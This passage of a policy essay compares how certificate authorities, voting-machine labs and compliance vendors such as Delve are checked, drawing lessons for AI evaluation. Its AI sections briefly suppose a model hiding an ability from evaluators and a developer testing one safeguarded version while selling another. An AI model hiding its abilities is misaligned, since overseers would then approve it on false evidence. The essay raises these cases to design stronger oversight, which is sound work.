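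When a browser maker removes a CA from its list, visitors to every site that uses that CA see a warning. DigiNotar was small enough to remove at once, but its removal still caused trouble. Associations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their members' signature certificates valid until the members had replacements, but lost their case. The Dutch tax authority kept using some DigiNotar certificates after most others were gone, with extra security measures. Fox-IT could not shut down two systems for examination because the tax and customs service needed them.

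Larger CAs have survived serious failures. Comodo issued nine false certificates after an attack in March 2011, and browsers continued to trust it. Unlike DigiNotar, it detected and reported the attack quickly, so its size may not explain why browsers treated the two differently. But a browser maker that breaks thousands of popular sites by removing a large CA risks losing users to a rival, and users who see too many warnings may learn to ignore them.

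Mozilla rejected only WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016, so existing customers could keep theirs for a while and find another supplier. The cut-off relied on dates set by companies that had falsified dates before, so Mozilla warned that it would immediately and permanently remove them for any further backdating. WoSign had proposed to continue issuing certificates only in China, but Mozilla refused to accept a lower standard for Chinese users. About ten months later, Microsoft announced that it would also remove the two CAs, citing backdating and other unacceptable practices (Microsoft, 2017).

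Symantec was harder to remove because so many sites depended on it. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual plan, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* later described release by release. DigiCert, another CA, bought Symantec's certificate business and offered free replacements. The main steps were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Cut-off for new certificates from Symantec's old system; Chrome 65 rejected any issued later |
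| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| May 2018 | Firefox 60 did the same |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejected the remaining certificates |
| 1 January 2019 | Companies could no longer switch off the change in Chrome |

Google stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates first because they carried the most risk. It had required Symantec to log all new certificates from 1 June 2016, so outsiders could inspect the later ones.

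This schedule was a compromise. Google had first proposed starting in August 2017, and Mozilla in late 2017. In October 2018, Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reported that well over 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates. Mozilla therefore postponed its final step (Mozilla, *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). The delays kept many sites from breaking but left users relying for longer on certificates that the browser makers considered unsafe.

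By 2024 the logs had made gradual removal more reliable. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA. Entrust had not been hacked, but Google cited six years of rule violations and unmet commitments to improve. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google judged Entrust's latest commitments too similar to earlier ones. Chrome applied the 11 November 2024 cut-off using the dates in the logs' signed promises, so Entrust could not avoid it by backdating certificates. Existing certificates worked until they expired.

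Google applied the same method in 2025 to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again because of repeated compliance failures. Chrome rejected certificates they issued after 31 July. This method takes full effect sooner as certificate lifetimes shorten. The maximum lifetime for new certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and industry rules will reduce it to 47 days in 2029.

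Gradual removal suits a CA that is careless but still in control of its systems. After a break-in like DigiNotar's, existing certificates may be fraudulent, and waiting for them to expire would leave users exposed.

### When nobody reads the log

Public logs expose unauthorised certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which offers its own monitoring service, did not notice them until September 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so users of its Edge browser could have been at risk.

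Many site owners rely on outside monitors to read the logs, but monitors can also fail. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested several monitors and found that none could guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates. An owner could check a monitor regularly and still miss a false certificate.

Even with perfect monitoring, a targeted attack on a few people could be over before browsers reject the false certificate. An attacker can use the certificate as soon as a log's operator has promised to include it, which may be up to a day before the entry appears. The domain owner then has to notice the entry and persuade the CA to revoke the certificate, and the revocation has to reach browsers.

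The logs can also fail. In 2020, attackers broke into a server that ran one of DigiCert's logs and may have obtained its signing key, which would have let them forge promises. Browsers require promises from more than one log, which limited the danger. In 2021, a hardware fault flipped a single bit in another DigiCert log, leaving an entry that no longer matched the root the log had signed. Outsiders noticed because the proofs failed, as they would have after a deliberate change, and the log had to stop accepting certificates.

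### Who checks the browser makers

Browser makers are private companies that verify the verifiers, and they have their own interests. Google makes the most popular browser, runs several logs and owns a CA that competes with the ones it removes. There is no sign that these interests influenced its decision on Entrust, but the decision did force Entrust's customers to find another supplier.

Openness provides some protection. Mozilla published its evidence against WoSign, invited comments and recorded Symantec's replies beside each accusation. It withdrew two of the accusations against Symantec, including a claim about a security flaw, when the evidence did not support them. Browser makers can also compare one another's decisions. However, one Mozilla official made the final decision on WoSign, and a rejected CA had no independent body to appeal to. DigiNotar's receiver, by contrast, could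 demand a hearing from OPTA and go to court.

The European Union has chosen to limit the browser makers' power. Secure web browsing was largely unregulated around the world in 2012, when Arnbak and van Eijk examined the first EU proposal in *Certificate Authority Collapse*. A 2024 amendment to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity, went much further. Its Article 45 requires browsers to recognise a special kind of website certificate, issued by CAs that EU governments supervise, and to display the site owner's verified identity.

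Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They feared that any EU government could force browsers to accept a CA it controlled and then use that CA to intercept traffic across Europe. They also objected that browsers could not impose security rules on these certificates beyond those in EU law, and that this might stop browsers from requiring logging. Supporters argued that a few American companies should not decide alone which European businesses could vouch for websites.

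The final law lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded concerns about a breach or the integrity of particular certificates. They must notify the authorities, and if the supervisor investigates and leaves the CA's status in place, it can ask them to end the precautions. According to a recital, browsers remain free to protect encryption and check website addresses as they think best. The two sides disagree about how much freedom that leaves.

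DigiNotar's history supports the critics on one point. The company was registered with the Dutch state as a provider of certificates for legally binding signatures and had passed the required audits, but a browser warning exposed the attack. However, the regulator, OPTA, did not supervise ordinary website certificates at the time, so the case is weaker evidence of how well a regulator with that responsibility would have performed.

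### What AI verification lacks

No company or public body checks an AI verifier's signature before letting people use a model. If an evaluator turned out to be corrupt, nothing could invalidate its reports overnight the way a browser update can invalidate a certificate authority's certificates. The large cloud platforms might be able to enforce such a check, since many customers reach models through them, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models or have invested in labs. Their conflict of interest would be stronger than Google's in the certificate market.

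The threat of removal is also credible because there are many CAs. Symantec's customers could get an equivalent certificate from another company in a day, often for free. If only three evaluators can test AI models for a dangerous ability, a regulator that removes one loses a third of its testing capacity, and a new evaluator would take years to build. Approvals with expiry dates would help, because a regulator could reject a verifier's new reports while developers replaced the old ones.

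AI also has no public record of every evaluation. Such a log could reveal hidden or altered reports. It could also reveal reports written after a model's release but dated before it, much as WoSign's backdated certificates were discovered.

But a log would not reveal that a safety report was wrong. Google could recognise a false certificate at once because it knew it had not asked for one, but a mistaken safety report could go unnoticed for years, even in a properly kept log.

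## Voting machines: outside examinations and audits of paper ballots

Voters cannot check an election result the way Google could spot a false certificate, because the ballot is secret and nobody can trace a vote from the booth to the final count. Before an election, US officials rely on certification of the voting machines, which depends on laboratories that the manufacturers pay. After the election, some states compare the machines' count with a sample of paper ballots.

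### How a voting machine gets certified

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, writes voluntary federal guidelines for voting systems and certifies systems that meet them. According to the EAC's outline of the process, a manufacturer registers with the commission and chooses an accredited laboratory. The laboratory drafts a test plan for the commission's approval, tests the system and submits a report, and the commission decides whether to certify the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, assesses the laboratories' competence, usually every two years.

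The manufacturer also pays for the tests. EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) requires laboratories to refuse any payment that depends on the result. Testers may not own shares in the manufacturer, and a laboratory may not test a system it helped to develop. But the manual does not count a contract for certification testing as a conflict of interest. Its definition therefore excludes the hope of winning the manufacturer's next contract, which is central to the economic models of rating agencies.

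Other rules make it harder for manufacturers to shop for a favourable result. A manufacturer cannot change laboratories during testing. If it withdraws a system, the commission announces this on its website, and a resubmitted system must go back to the same laboratory. A manufacturer can still choose a more lenient laboratory for its next product. Contracts for AI evaluations could easily copy these rules to stop AI companies from quietly dropping evaluators whose early results they dislike.

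### The laboratory that failed its own review

Before July 2006, an association of state election directors accredited the laboratories. One of them, Ciber, tested the software of most electronic voting systems then in use. When the EAC took over, it reviewed three existing laboratories for interim accreditation. It approved SysTest and Wyle that August but not Ciber.

Wilkey (2007), in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*, writes that the commission required Ciber to develop its own standard tests, without relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers, and to introduce quality control to make sure every required test was done. A second assessment in December found real improvement but also unresolved problems.

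The commission did not tell election officials any of this before the November 2006 elections. *The New York Times* revealed it the following January. *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* reported that Ciber had been allowed to certify software patches in the meantime. The commission's spokeswoman replied that Ciber had not lost its accreditation because it had never received one, and that the commission would announce its decision when it had made one. New York State halted a $3 million contract with Ciber to test the state's machines, Computerwoche reported.

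The commission ended Ciber's interim application in June 2007. Its chair attributed the decision to an unreported change in key staff (Davidson, 2007). Two Ciber employees had gone to work for Wyle, so they remained in the business of testing voting machines. Ciber had already applied under the permanent programme by June 2007, and the commission accredited it in October 2008, with extra observation of its work (EAC's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008)).

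The interim review was limited. Freeman (2007), in *EAC Interim Accreditation Program*, explains that he was the only assessor and could not go through every item on his checklist in detail. He mostly checked whether the laboratories had written procedures and records showing that staff followed them. He also had them review a short piece of source code with known faults, a small version of the seeded tests in Rahman's theory. The rest of the review could confirm that a laboratory was well organised, but not that it would catch serious flaws.

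### Examiners who tried to break the machines

In 2003, source code for a Diebold touchscreen voting machine appeared on the internet. Diebold's systems were in use in 37 states, and this model kept no paper record of votes. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) found that voters could cast unlimited votes without the terminal's software detecting it, and that insiders could alter votes or link them to individual voters. It concluded that the system was unsuitable for a general election, regardless of any certification it had received.

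Maryland and Ohio hired firms to make their own assessments. One of Maryland's firms, RABA, carried out some of the attacks in a mock election. The other, SAIC, made many of the same observations about the code but objected that the researchers had not understood how Maryland ran its elections. Diebold responded similarly to a later Princeton study, pointing out that officials protect machines with security tape and numbered seals. The Princeton researchers replied on the blog Freedom to Tinker that their paper had already explained why such measures would not prevent the attacks.

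California went further in 2007, when its Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that the state had already approved. Blaze, who took part, writes in *California voting systems code review now released* that the review employed 42 researchers for about two months. Separate teams read the source code, studied the documents, tested access for disabled voters and tried to break in.

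*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) records that the red teams could compromise all three systems. The teams ignored any safeguards that counties might have added, such as guards or seals. Their tests therefore show that the machines were weak, but not that an attacker could have changed the outcome of a properly run election. The reviewers of Sequoia's code, quoted by EFF, doubted that any practical precautions could make up for some of its faults without a comprehensive redesign.

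The documents showed how a weak system had passed testing. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) calls Ciber's report on Diebold's central vote-counting software "brief and perfunctory". Its 16 pages mostly repeated generalities from the federal standard, with too little detail to show what Ciber had tested or found. The server that Diebold supplied also contained an apparently uncertified program for publishing results. The program appeared in a file listing attached to an earlier Ciber report, but Ciber had not commented on it.

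Diebold had also given Ciber much stricter security policies than those in its customers' manuals. A county that followed its manual might therefore have run a less secure system than the one Ciber approved. An AI developer could create the same gap by giving an evaluator a model with one set of safeguards and selling it with another.

Testers paid by the manufacturer did not always do poor work. Hoke and Kettyle found Wyle's reports on Diebold's hardware reasonably thorough. Wyle could use standard methods for much of its work, such as electrical and environmental tests, while software reviewers had to design more of their own. AI evaluators are closer to Ciber's position. Testers working for California had less access to the vendor's information than the federal laboratories, but their reports were far better than Ciber's. That fits the theory that who pays for testing affects its quality,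 though the testers also differed in skill.

### The Dominion report

Georgia spent $138 million on a voting system based on Dominion's ImageCast X, a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot. Plaintiffs who wanted voters to fill in ballots by hand sued the state, and their expert, the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, examined the equipment. He and Drew Springall finished a 96-page report in 2021 that described many security problems. The court kept it sealed for about two years because the judge feared it might help hackers.

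The judge did allow the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to see it. CISA (2022) then published an advisory that confirmed vulnerabilities in some versions of the ImageCast X and listed precautions. According to the advisory, exploiting the vulnerabilities would require access to the machines, to the election management system or to files being transferred to the machines. The agency's executive director said that states' normal procedures would detect an attack and often prevent it, so the flaws were very unlikely to affect an election (WISH-TV's *Federal review says Dominion software flaws haven’t been exploited in elections*).

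Dominion defended its machines, and its lawyers hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to review Halderman's claims (*Independent Technical Review*, 2022). Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, said in a statement published by AllOnGeorgia that MITRE's report confirmed the state's elections were secure. But the precautions fail if outsiders can reach the equipment, and in January 2021 people working with allies of Donald Trump copied voting software at an election office in Coffee County, Georgia.

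Halderman worked for the plaintiffs and MITRE for the manufacturer, and Murrie's experiment with forensic experts is a reason to be cautious about both. CISA, which worked for neither side, agreed with Halderman that the flaws were real and with Dominion that an attack on an election was unlikely. It also faced accusations of bias. Its final advisory only mentioned that states could choose to print ballots without barcodes, and Halderman told KRDO that this change from the draft dramatically weakened the protection. One plaintiff blamed the change on pressure from election officials.

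These examiners got access through a leak, a state review and a lawsuit, not through the certification process. Manufacturers could also slow them down. Diebold's technical documents reached the California team on the day its analysis was supposed to end. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier complained that vendors faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, then added in an update that Bowen had withdrawn approval from another system, ES&S's InkaVote Plus, because its maker had not complied with the review. An AI regulator would have similar leverage only if it could keep an unexamined model off the market.

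### Weak machines and false claims of stolen votes

None of these examinations showed that anyone had changed votes in a real election. Halderman agrees there is no evidence that anyone exploited the Dominion flaws in 2020, according to Fortune (2022). To show that an attack happened, an investigator would need evidence from that election, such as altered files or paper ballots that don't match the count.

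Trump and his allies nevertheless claimed that Dominion's machines had been used to steal the 2020 election. Fox News broadcast such claims, and Dominion sued it for defamation. Fox settled the case for $787.5 million in April 2023, after the judge had ruled that the statements about Dominion were false.

### Customers who could not leave

After finding the three California systems inadequate, Bowen withdrew their approval and restored it with extra security conditions (ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*). Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* describes how even this compromise left officials in many counties scrambling to prepare for a presidential primary six months later. A full ban would have forced them to buy new machines, retrain thousands of poll workers and redesign ballots in that time. Browser makers faced the same problem with Symantec.

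A few companies dominate the market, so dissatisfied customers have little choice. Dominion's equipment was in use in 27 states in 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and New Hampshire had certified only two vendors. Secrecy has also made suppliers hard to compare. Even CIBER's *Diebold Election Systems, Inc. Source Code Review and Functional Testing* (2006), a test report prepared for Diebold, carried a notice that it contained Diebold's proprietary information. The EAC now publishes test reports but omits most trade secrets.

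Customers also have no say in who owns their vendor. Diebold renamed its voting business Premier and sold it to ES&S in 2009. The Justice Department made ES&S give up Premier's products on competition grounds. Dominion bought those products and Sequoia in 2010, which gave it two of the three product lines that California's reviewers had broken into.

In October 2025, Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official, bought Dominion for an undisclosed sum and renamed it Liberty Vote. He also owns KNOWiNK, which makes the electronic lists that poll workers use to check in voters. A county that buys from both companies now depends on one owner to check in voters and count their votes. As part of the deal, Dominion was asked to settle its remaining lawsuits against Trump's allies and media friendly to him, and it did (The Independent's *Dominion, the voting firm baselessly attacked by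 Trump after 2020 election*).

The sale of Dominion Voting Systems to Liberty Vote surprised state and local officials, according to Spotlight PA (2025). They later heard that the new owner did not plan to change staff, cancel contracts or overhaul products. Boulder County in Colorado, a customer since 2017, told voters that it still trusted the equipment and that the state's safeguards had not changed (*Statement on the Purchase of Dominion Voting Systems by Liberty Vote* (2025)). New Hampshire regulators questioned a Liberty Vote executive in December 2025, two months after the sale (Votebeat (2026)).

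There is no sign that the new owner has misused the machines. But the officials who relied on them had no chance to object before the sale, and an AI regulator could be in the same position if an investor with stakes in a lab bought the regulator's monitoring vendor. A contract could require advance notice of a sale and let the regulator end the contract and keep its records. The EAC's rules for test laboratories are weaker, requiring notice only within 15 days of a change in ownership.

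### Software independence

Even honest and skilled testers cannot prove that a large program has no faults, or be sure that the program they tested is the one running on election day. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed designing elections so that the result does not depend on such proof. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

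A paperless touchscreen fails this test. If its software records a vote for the wrong candidate, there is no other record to check, and a recount will repeat the error. A scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes, even if its software is just as badly written, because people can find its mistakes by counting the paper themselves.

Software independence only makes errors detectable, so someone still has to look for them, just as someone has to read the certificate logs. Almost all US voting equipment now leaves a paper trail, according to Fortune (2025). Counting all the paper by hand after every election would be slow and expensive, so some states check a sample.

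### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen ballots that limits the chance of a wrong outcome standing. Stark (2023), a statistician who developed the method, specifies that the audit must never change a correct outcome and that its chance of failing to correct a wrong one must be no greater than the risk limit. A 10% risk limit means that the audit will correct a wrong outcome at least 90% of the time, not that there is a 10% chance that the reported winner lost.

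The most efficient kind compares individual ballots with the machine's record of them:

1. Officials list every container of ballots and how many it holds, and check the total against the number of people who voted.
2. They save the machine's record of how it read each ballot, so that nobody can change it after learning which ballots the auditors will inspect.
3. In public, they roll dice to produce a starting number for a program that selects ballots at random. Observers can run the same program to check the selection.
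4. Auditors fetch the selected ballots, read them by eye and compare each one with the machine's record.
5. They calculate whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. If it is not, they inspect more ballots, and if necessary they count them all by hand and correct the result.

Suppose 100,000 people vote and the machines report 51,000 votes for Alice and 49,000 for Bob. Alice's lead is 2,000 votes, or 2% of all ballots. Auditors call this percentage the diluted margin because they divide the lead by the total number of ballots cast, including any with no vote in that contest.

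If Alice did not win, the machines must have overstated her lead by at least 2,000 votes. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to her lead, by turning a vote for Bob into a vote for her. The machines must therefore have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. The chance that a random ballot was read correctly is then at most 99%, and the chance that 230 random ballots were all read correctly is at most 0.99²³⁰, or just under 10%. If auditors inspect 230 random ballots and find no errors, they can stop.

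That simple calculation allows for no mistakes, since a single reversed vote would force a full count. Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) uses a slightly larger sample: 4.8 divided by the diluted margin when there are no discrepancies, or 240 ballots at a 2% margin. If the auditors find that a ballot the machine counted for Alice is really blank, they must inspect about 70 more. If it is really a vote for Bob, they must inspect about 350 more.

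Some scanners do not keep records that auditors can match to individual ballots. Auditors can then only draw ballots until the sample itself gives strong evidence that Alice won, much like an opinion poll. The table shows the approximate number of ballots needed in a two-candidate contest with a 10% risk limit, if the reported result is correct:

| Margin | Comparing each ballot with its record, no discrepancies | Ballots only, on average |
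|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 470 |
| 5% | 96 | 1,900 |
| 2% | 240 | 11,600 |
| 1% | 480 | 46,000 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots auditors need to check. A 2% margin calls for about 240 comparisons whether 100,000 or 10 million people voted. Close contests require larger samples because fewer errors are enough to change the winner, and auditors must check more ballots to have a good chance of finding one.

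### Audits in real elections

California counties ran the first risk-limiting audits in 2008, and Colorado began statewide audits in 2017. In Georgia, the 2020 presidential contest was so close that officials counted all roughly five million ballots by hand. The hand count confirmed Joe Biden's victory. It is much stronger evidence against the claims about Dominion than any security report, because it did not use Dominion's software to tally the votes. Many people continued to believe the claims anyway.

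Georgia's 2022 audit compared hand counts with machine totals for whole batches of ballots, so it examined more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark calculates that ONEAudit, a newer method that makes better use of the machines' records, would have needed about 1,300. A 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, combined two kinds of audit and measured a risk of 3.7%, while ONEAudit gives a risk of 2% on the same data. Better machine records can therefore greatly reduce the work of checking, even though the auditors do not trust the machine.

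### When a machine marks the ballot

An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it checks. If officials lose ballots or someone replaces them, even a perfect hand count can confirm the wrong winner. A more common dispute concerns ballot-marking devices such as the ImageCast X, which print a ballot after the voter chooses candidates on a screen.

In Georgia, the printed ballot carried a barcode for the scanner and a list of the voter's choices in words. Voters cannot read the barcode. If a hacked device printed a false barcode but correct words, auditors who read the words would find the mismatch. If it printed the wrong candidate in both places, only the voter could notice. In a mock election study that Halderman's research group published in 2020, every printed ballot contained an error. Among participants who were not encouraged to check their ballots, only 6.6% reported the error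 to a poll worker.

Supporters argue that ballot-marking devices help voters with disabilities and prevent the unclear marks people make with pens. Reminding voters to check their ballots also raises the share who notice errors. Critics would limit the devices to voters who need them. If most voters mark ballots by hand, a hacked device can alter only a few votes, and auditors can rely on the rest.

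If a device changed many ballots, some voters would complain, but they could not prove what they had pressed on the screen. An official would have to guess whether the machine had failed or the voters had made mistakes. Even if everyone agreed that the machine was faulty, no correct paper record would exist, so the only full remedy would be a new election.

### What could serve as paper for an AI evaluation

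The nearest equivalent to a ballot in an AI evaluation is a transcript, the full record of a question and the model's answer. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 answers and reports that 3% gave dangerous help, below a legal limit of 5%. If the true figure were 5% or more, the evaluator must have wrongly passed at least 200 answers, or 2% of the total. A second team could check for this by regrading a random sample. If at least 200 answers had been wrongly passed, the chance that a sample of 114 would include none of them is just under 10%.

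For this to work, the evaluator would have to save all the transcripts before anyone drew the sample, as election officials save the machine's records. The second team would also need to grade reliably, which is harder than reading a mark beside a candidate's name. Regrading a sample would cost much less than repeating the whole evaluation.

Like a back-check, an audit of test transcripts could not show that the test measured the right thing. A hand-marked ballot records the voter's decision without involving the voting machine. A transcript is the output of the model under examination, so it resembles a ballot that a machine has printed and no voter has checked. If the model hides an ability, every transcript can be genuine and every grade correct while the conclusion is wrong.

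Better evidence would have to come from outside the model. For the pathogen claim, scientists could ask volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, some with the model's help and some without. They could then examine what each group produced, and neither the model nor the developer would control that measurement. This trial is much slower than counting 240 ballots, and it can miss a danger that appears only with more skilled users or a different task.

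## Compliance software vendors: case reports

An accountant checking how a company protects its customers' data has to rely largely on documents, such as policies, screenshots and log entries. Private software firms now collect much of this evidence, and some also help draft the accountants' reports. Most of what the public knows about how these firms' products fail comes from individual cases that customers, journalists and security researchers have uncovered.

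### What the software does

Regulatory technology, or "regtech", is software that helps companies follow rules and prove that they have. Compliance automation tools are a type of regtech that can check, for example, whether every laptop in a company encrypts its disk. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, clients used to send auditors dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets, but these tools can put the same evidence into one dashboard that updates itself.

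Banks use screening tools to check customers against lists of politicians, people under sanctions and people linked to crime. The software also flags near matches because names can have several spellings. An employee then decides whether the customer is the person on the list. Transaction monitoring tools look for suspicious patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. Other tools draft the reports that banks send to the authorities. Some newer products use AI agents for this kind of work. The start-up investor Y Combinator (2026) lists one, TovenAI, that handles data for compliance teams at trading firms and connects to more than 30 other systems.

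A bank can test a screening tool by entering the name of someone under sanctions and checking whether the tool raises an alert. An AI regulator could run a similar test on compliance software by removing a required document from a developer's safety file. The software should flag the missing document, but it still wouldn't check whether the remaining documents are accurate.

### How a SOC 2 report should be made

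The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, which describe a service company's security controls. A proper examination has these steps:

1. The company describes its system and controls, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate.
2. An independent auditor designs tests to suit that company's risks.
3. The auditor gathers evidence and carries out the tests. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.
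4. The auditor writes up the result of each test and gives an overall opinion.

Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report under US state law. The report is meant to give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, but Pawlicki stresses that it is not a certification. It can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies with the same SOC 2 badge may have passed very different examinations.

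Most software vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign audit reports. Many refer their customers to auditors instead, which gives the auditors a reason to please the vendor. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns against contracts in which the vendor sets the audit fee or deadline, charges the auditor for access to evidence, or forbids the auditor to criticise it.

An auditor that depends on a vendor for referrals risks losing more than one client by being strict. If the vendor supplies 80% of the auditor's profit and stops referring customers to strict auditors, then by the earlier reasoning about fees and reputation, staying silent is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 80%.

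Auditors were complaining about copied reports before the Delve case became public. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026 that any five reports from some suppliers would differ only in the client's logo. Schellman competes with those suppliers, but anyone with access to the reports could check the claim.

### The accusations against Delve

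Delve is a compliance software company that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant within days and raised $32 million in July 2025. By early 2026 it had more than 1,700 customers.

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of those customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. The email also claimed that Delve was writing the auditors' reports. Kaushik replied to customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, but that the claims about the audits were false and the customers' reports remained valid.

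Some customers investigated further, and by 19 March 2026 one had published the results under a pseudonym. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company gave its customers false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent the reports to firms that signed them without checking.

DeepDelver's employer had been a Delve customer. According to the post, the employer could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work, and the page included a data recovery test that never took place. Delve's platform offered ready-made board meeting minutes, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents, which the customer could accept with a click. Delve allegedly recorded that some employees had completed security training and background checks when they had done neither. When the employer's customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software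 answered about 70% of the questions, often by repeating claims from the inaccurate policies.

DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet about false answers. The admission makes the account more believable in one way, since the author had little to gain from it, but the conduct also gives the author a reason to shift the blame to Delve.

Delve first offered the company a SOC 2 package for $15,000, but eventually charged $6,000 for the package plus a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver also reports that a director of one audit firm offered to arrange both examinations for less than $2,000. As with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat, such a low price suggests, but does not prove, that nobody did all the work.

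### How alike the drafts were

The leaked files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. DeepDelver searched them for identical passages and also examined the security pages that Delve's customers had published, an analysis that Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, summarises:

| What matched | How many |
|---|---|
| The same sentence about software that scans devices | 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
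| The same ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
| The same tests and conclusions | 259 of 259 Type II drafts |
| The same set of security controls | 321 of 322 public security pages |

The 99.8% figure in some coverage of the case comes from the first row. It is the share of drafts that contained one particular sentence, not the share of text that the drafts had in common.

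Delve answers that standard frameworks produce similar reports. This could explain why hundreds of companies list the same controls, but not why they all got the same test results. For example, every Type II draft stated that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. If 90% of companies lose no customers in the period a report covers, and one company's losses do not affect another's, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about one in 700 billion. Even if the figure were 99%, the chance would be only 7%. All the drafts also omitted the same word from a sentence reporting that there had been no security incidents.

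Other drafts suggest that someone wrote the conclusions in advance. Several contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the customer had described its system. One, apparently a trial run, had the letter "g" in place of the company's name and also contained an auditor's report. Another had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number inside.

An auditor could still have replaced this text before signing, but DeepDelver compared drafts with published reports for several companies, including the payments firm Ziina, and found that the auditor had added only a signature. If the same is true of the other companies, the Type II reports as a group cannot reflect separate testing of each company. This pattern would not show which companies had poor security, because a company with a worthless report may still protect its data well.

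Each customer saw only its own report, which looked normal. The copying became obvious only when someone compared hundreds of reports, which most customers can't do because SOC 2 reports are confidential. A regulator that collected every report by an AI verifier could quickly make the same comparison, but it would have to look for identical results and reasoning, since good evaluators also reuse their methods.

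### Delve's account

Delve denied producing fake evidence or issuing audit reports in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said its platform organises evidence and gives auditors access to it, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of accredited firms. According to Delve, the minutes and policies were only templates that customers were supposed to correct, and auditors had supplied the report templates.

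By this account, customers received a draft report to edit, and licensed auditors then tested the controls and issued the final version. Both sides therefore agree that a draft existed before the auditors finished testing, but they disagree about whether the auditors did any real testing afterwards. The response does not explain why the drafts already contained test results.

Delve also disputes DeepDelver's claim that its main auditors were Indian firms with little more than a US postal address. An auditor's location matters less than whether the person signing the report holds a US state licence, which customers can check with the state board that issued it.

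In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. These steps suggest that Delve saw problems in its process, but Kaushik did not admit to any false reports.

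Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had posed as a customer to steal internal data for a smear campaign. A theft would raise questions about the author's motives and omissions, but it would not make the files false, and Kaushik identified the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own. The theft claim also fits poorly with his email to customers after the leak, in which he attributed the exposure to human error and told them that no outsider had entered the platform.

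### Investors, accountants and courts

Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory in early April, which Kocalar described as "parting ways" (The Tech, 2026). Another investor, Insight Partners, appeared to delete posts about its investment but later restored the main one, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names several customers that announced moves to rivals, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow. Investors and customers can leave for fear of bad publicity, so their departures are weak evidence of what happened.

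The AICPA published a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards. In the notice, the AICPA promised to act if it found that auditors broke the rules, but it made no finding against Delve or anyone else.

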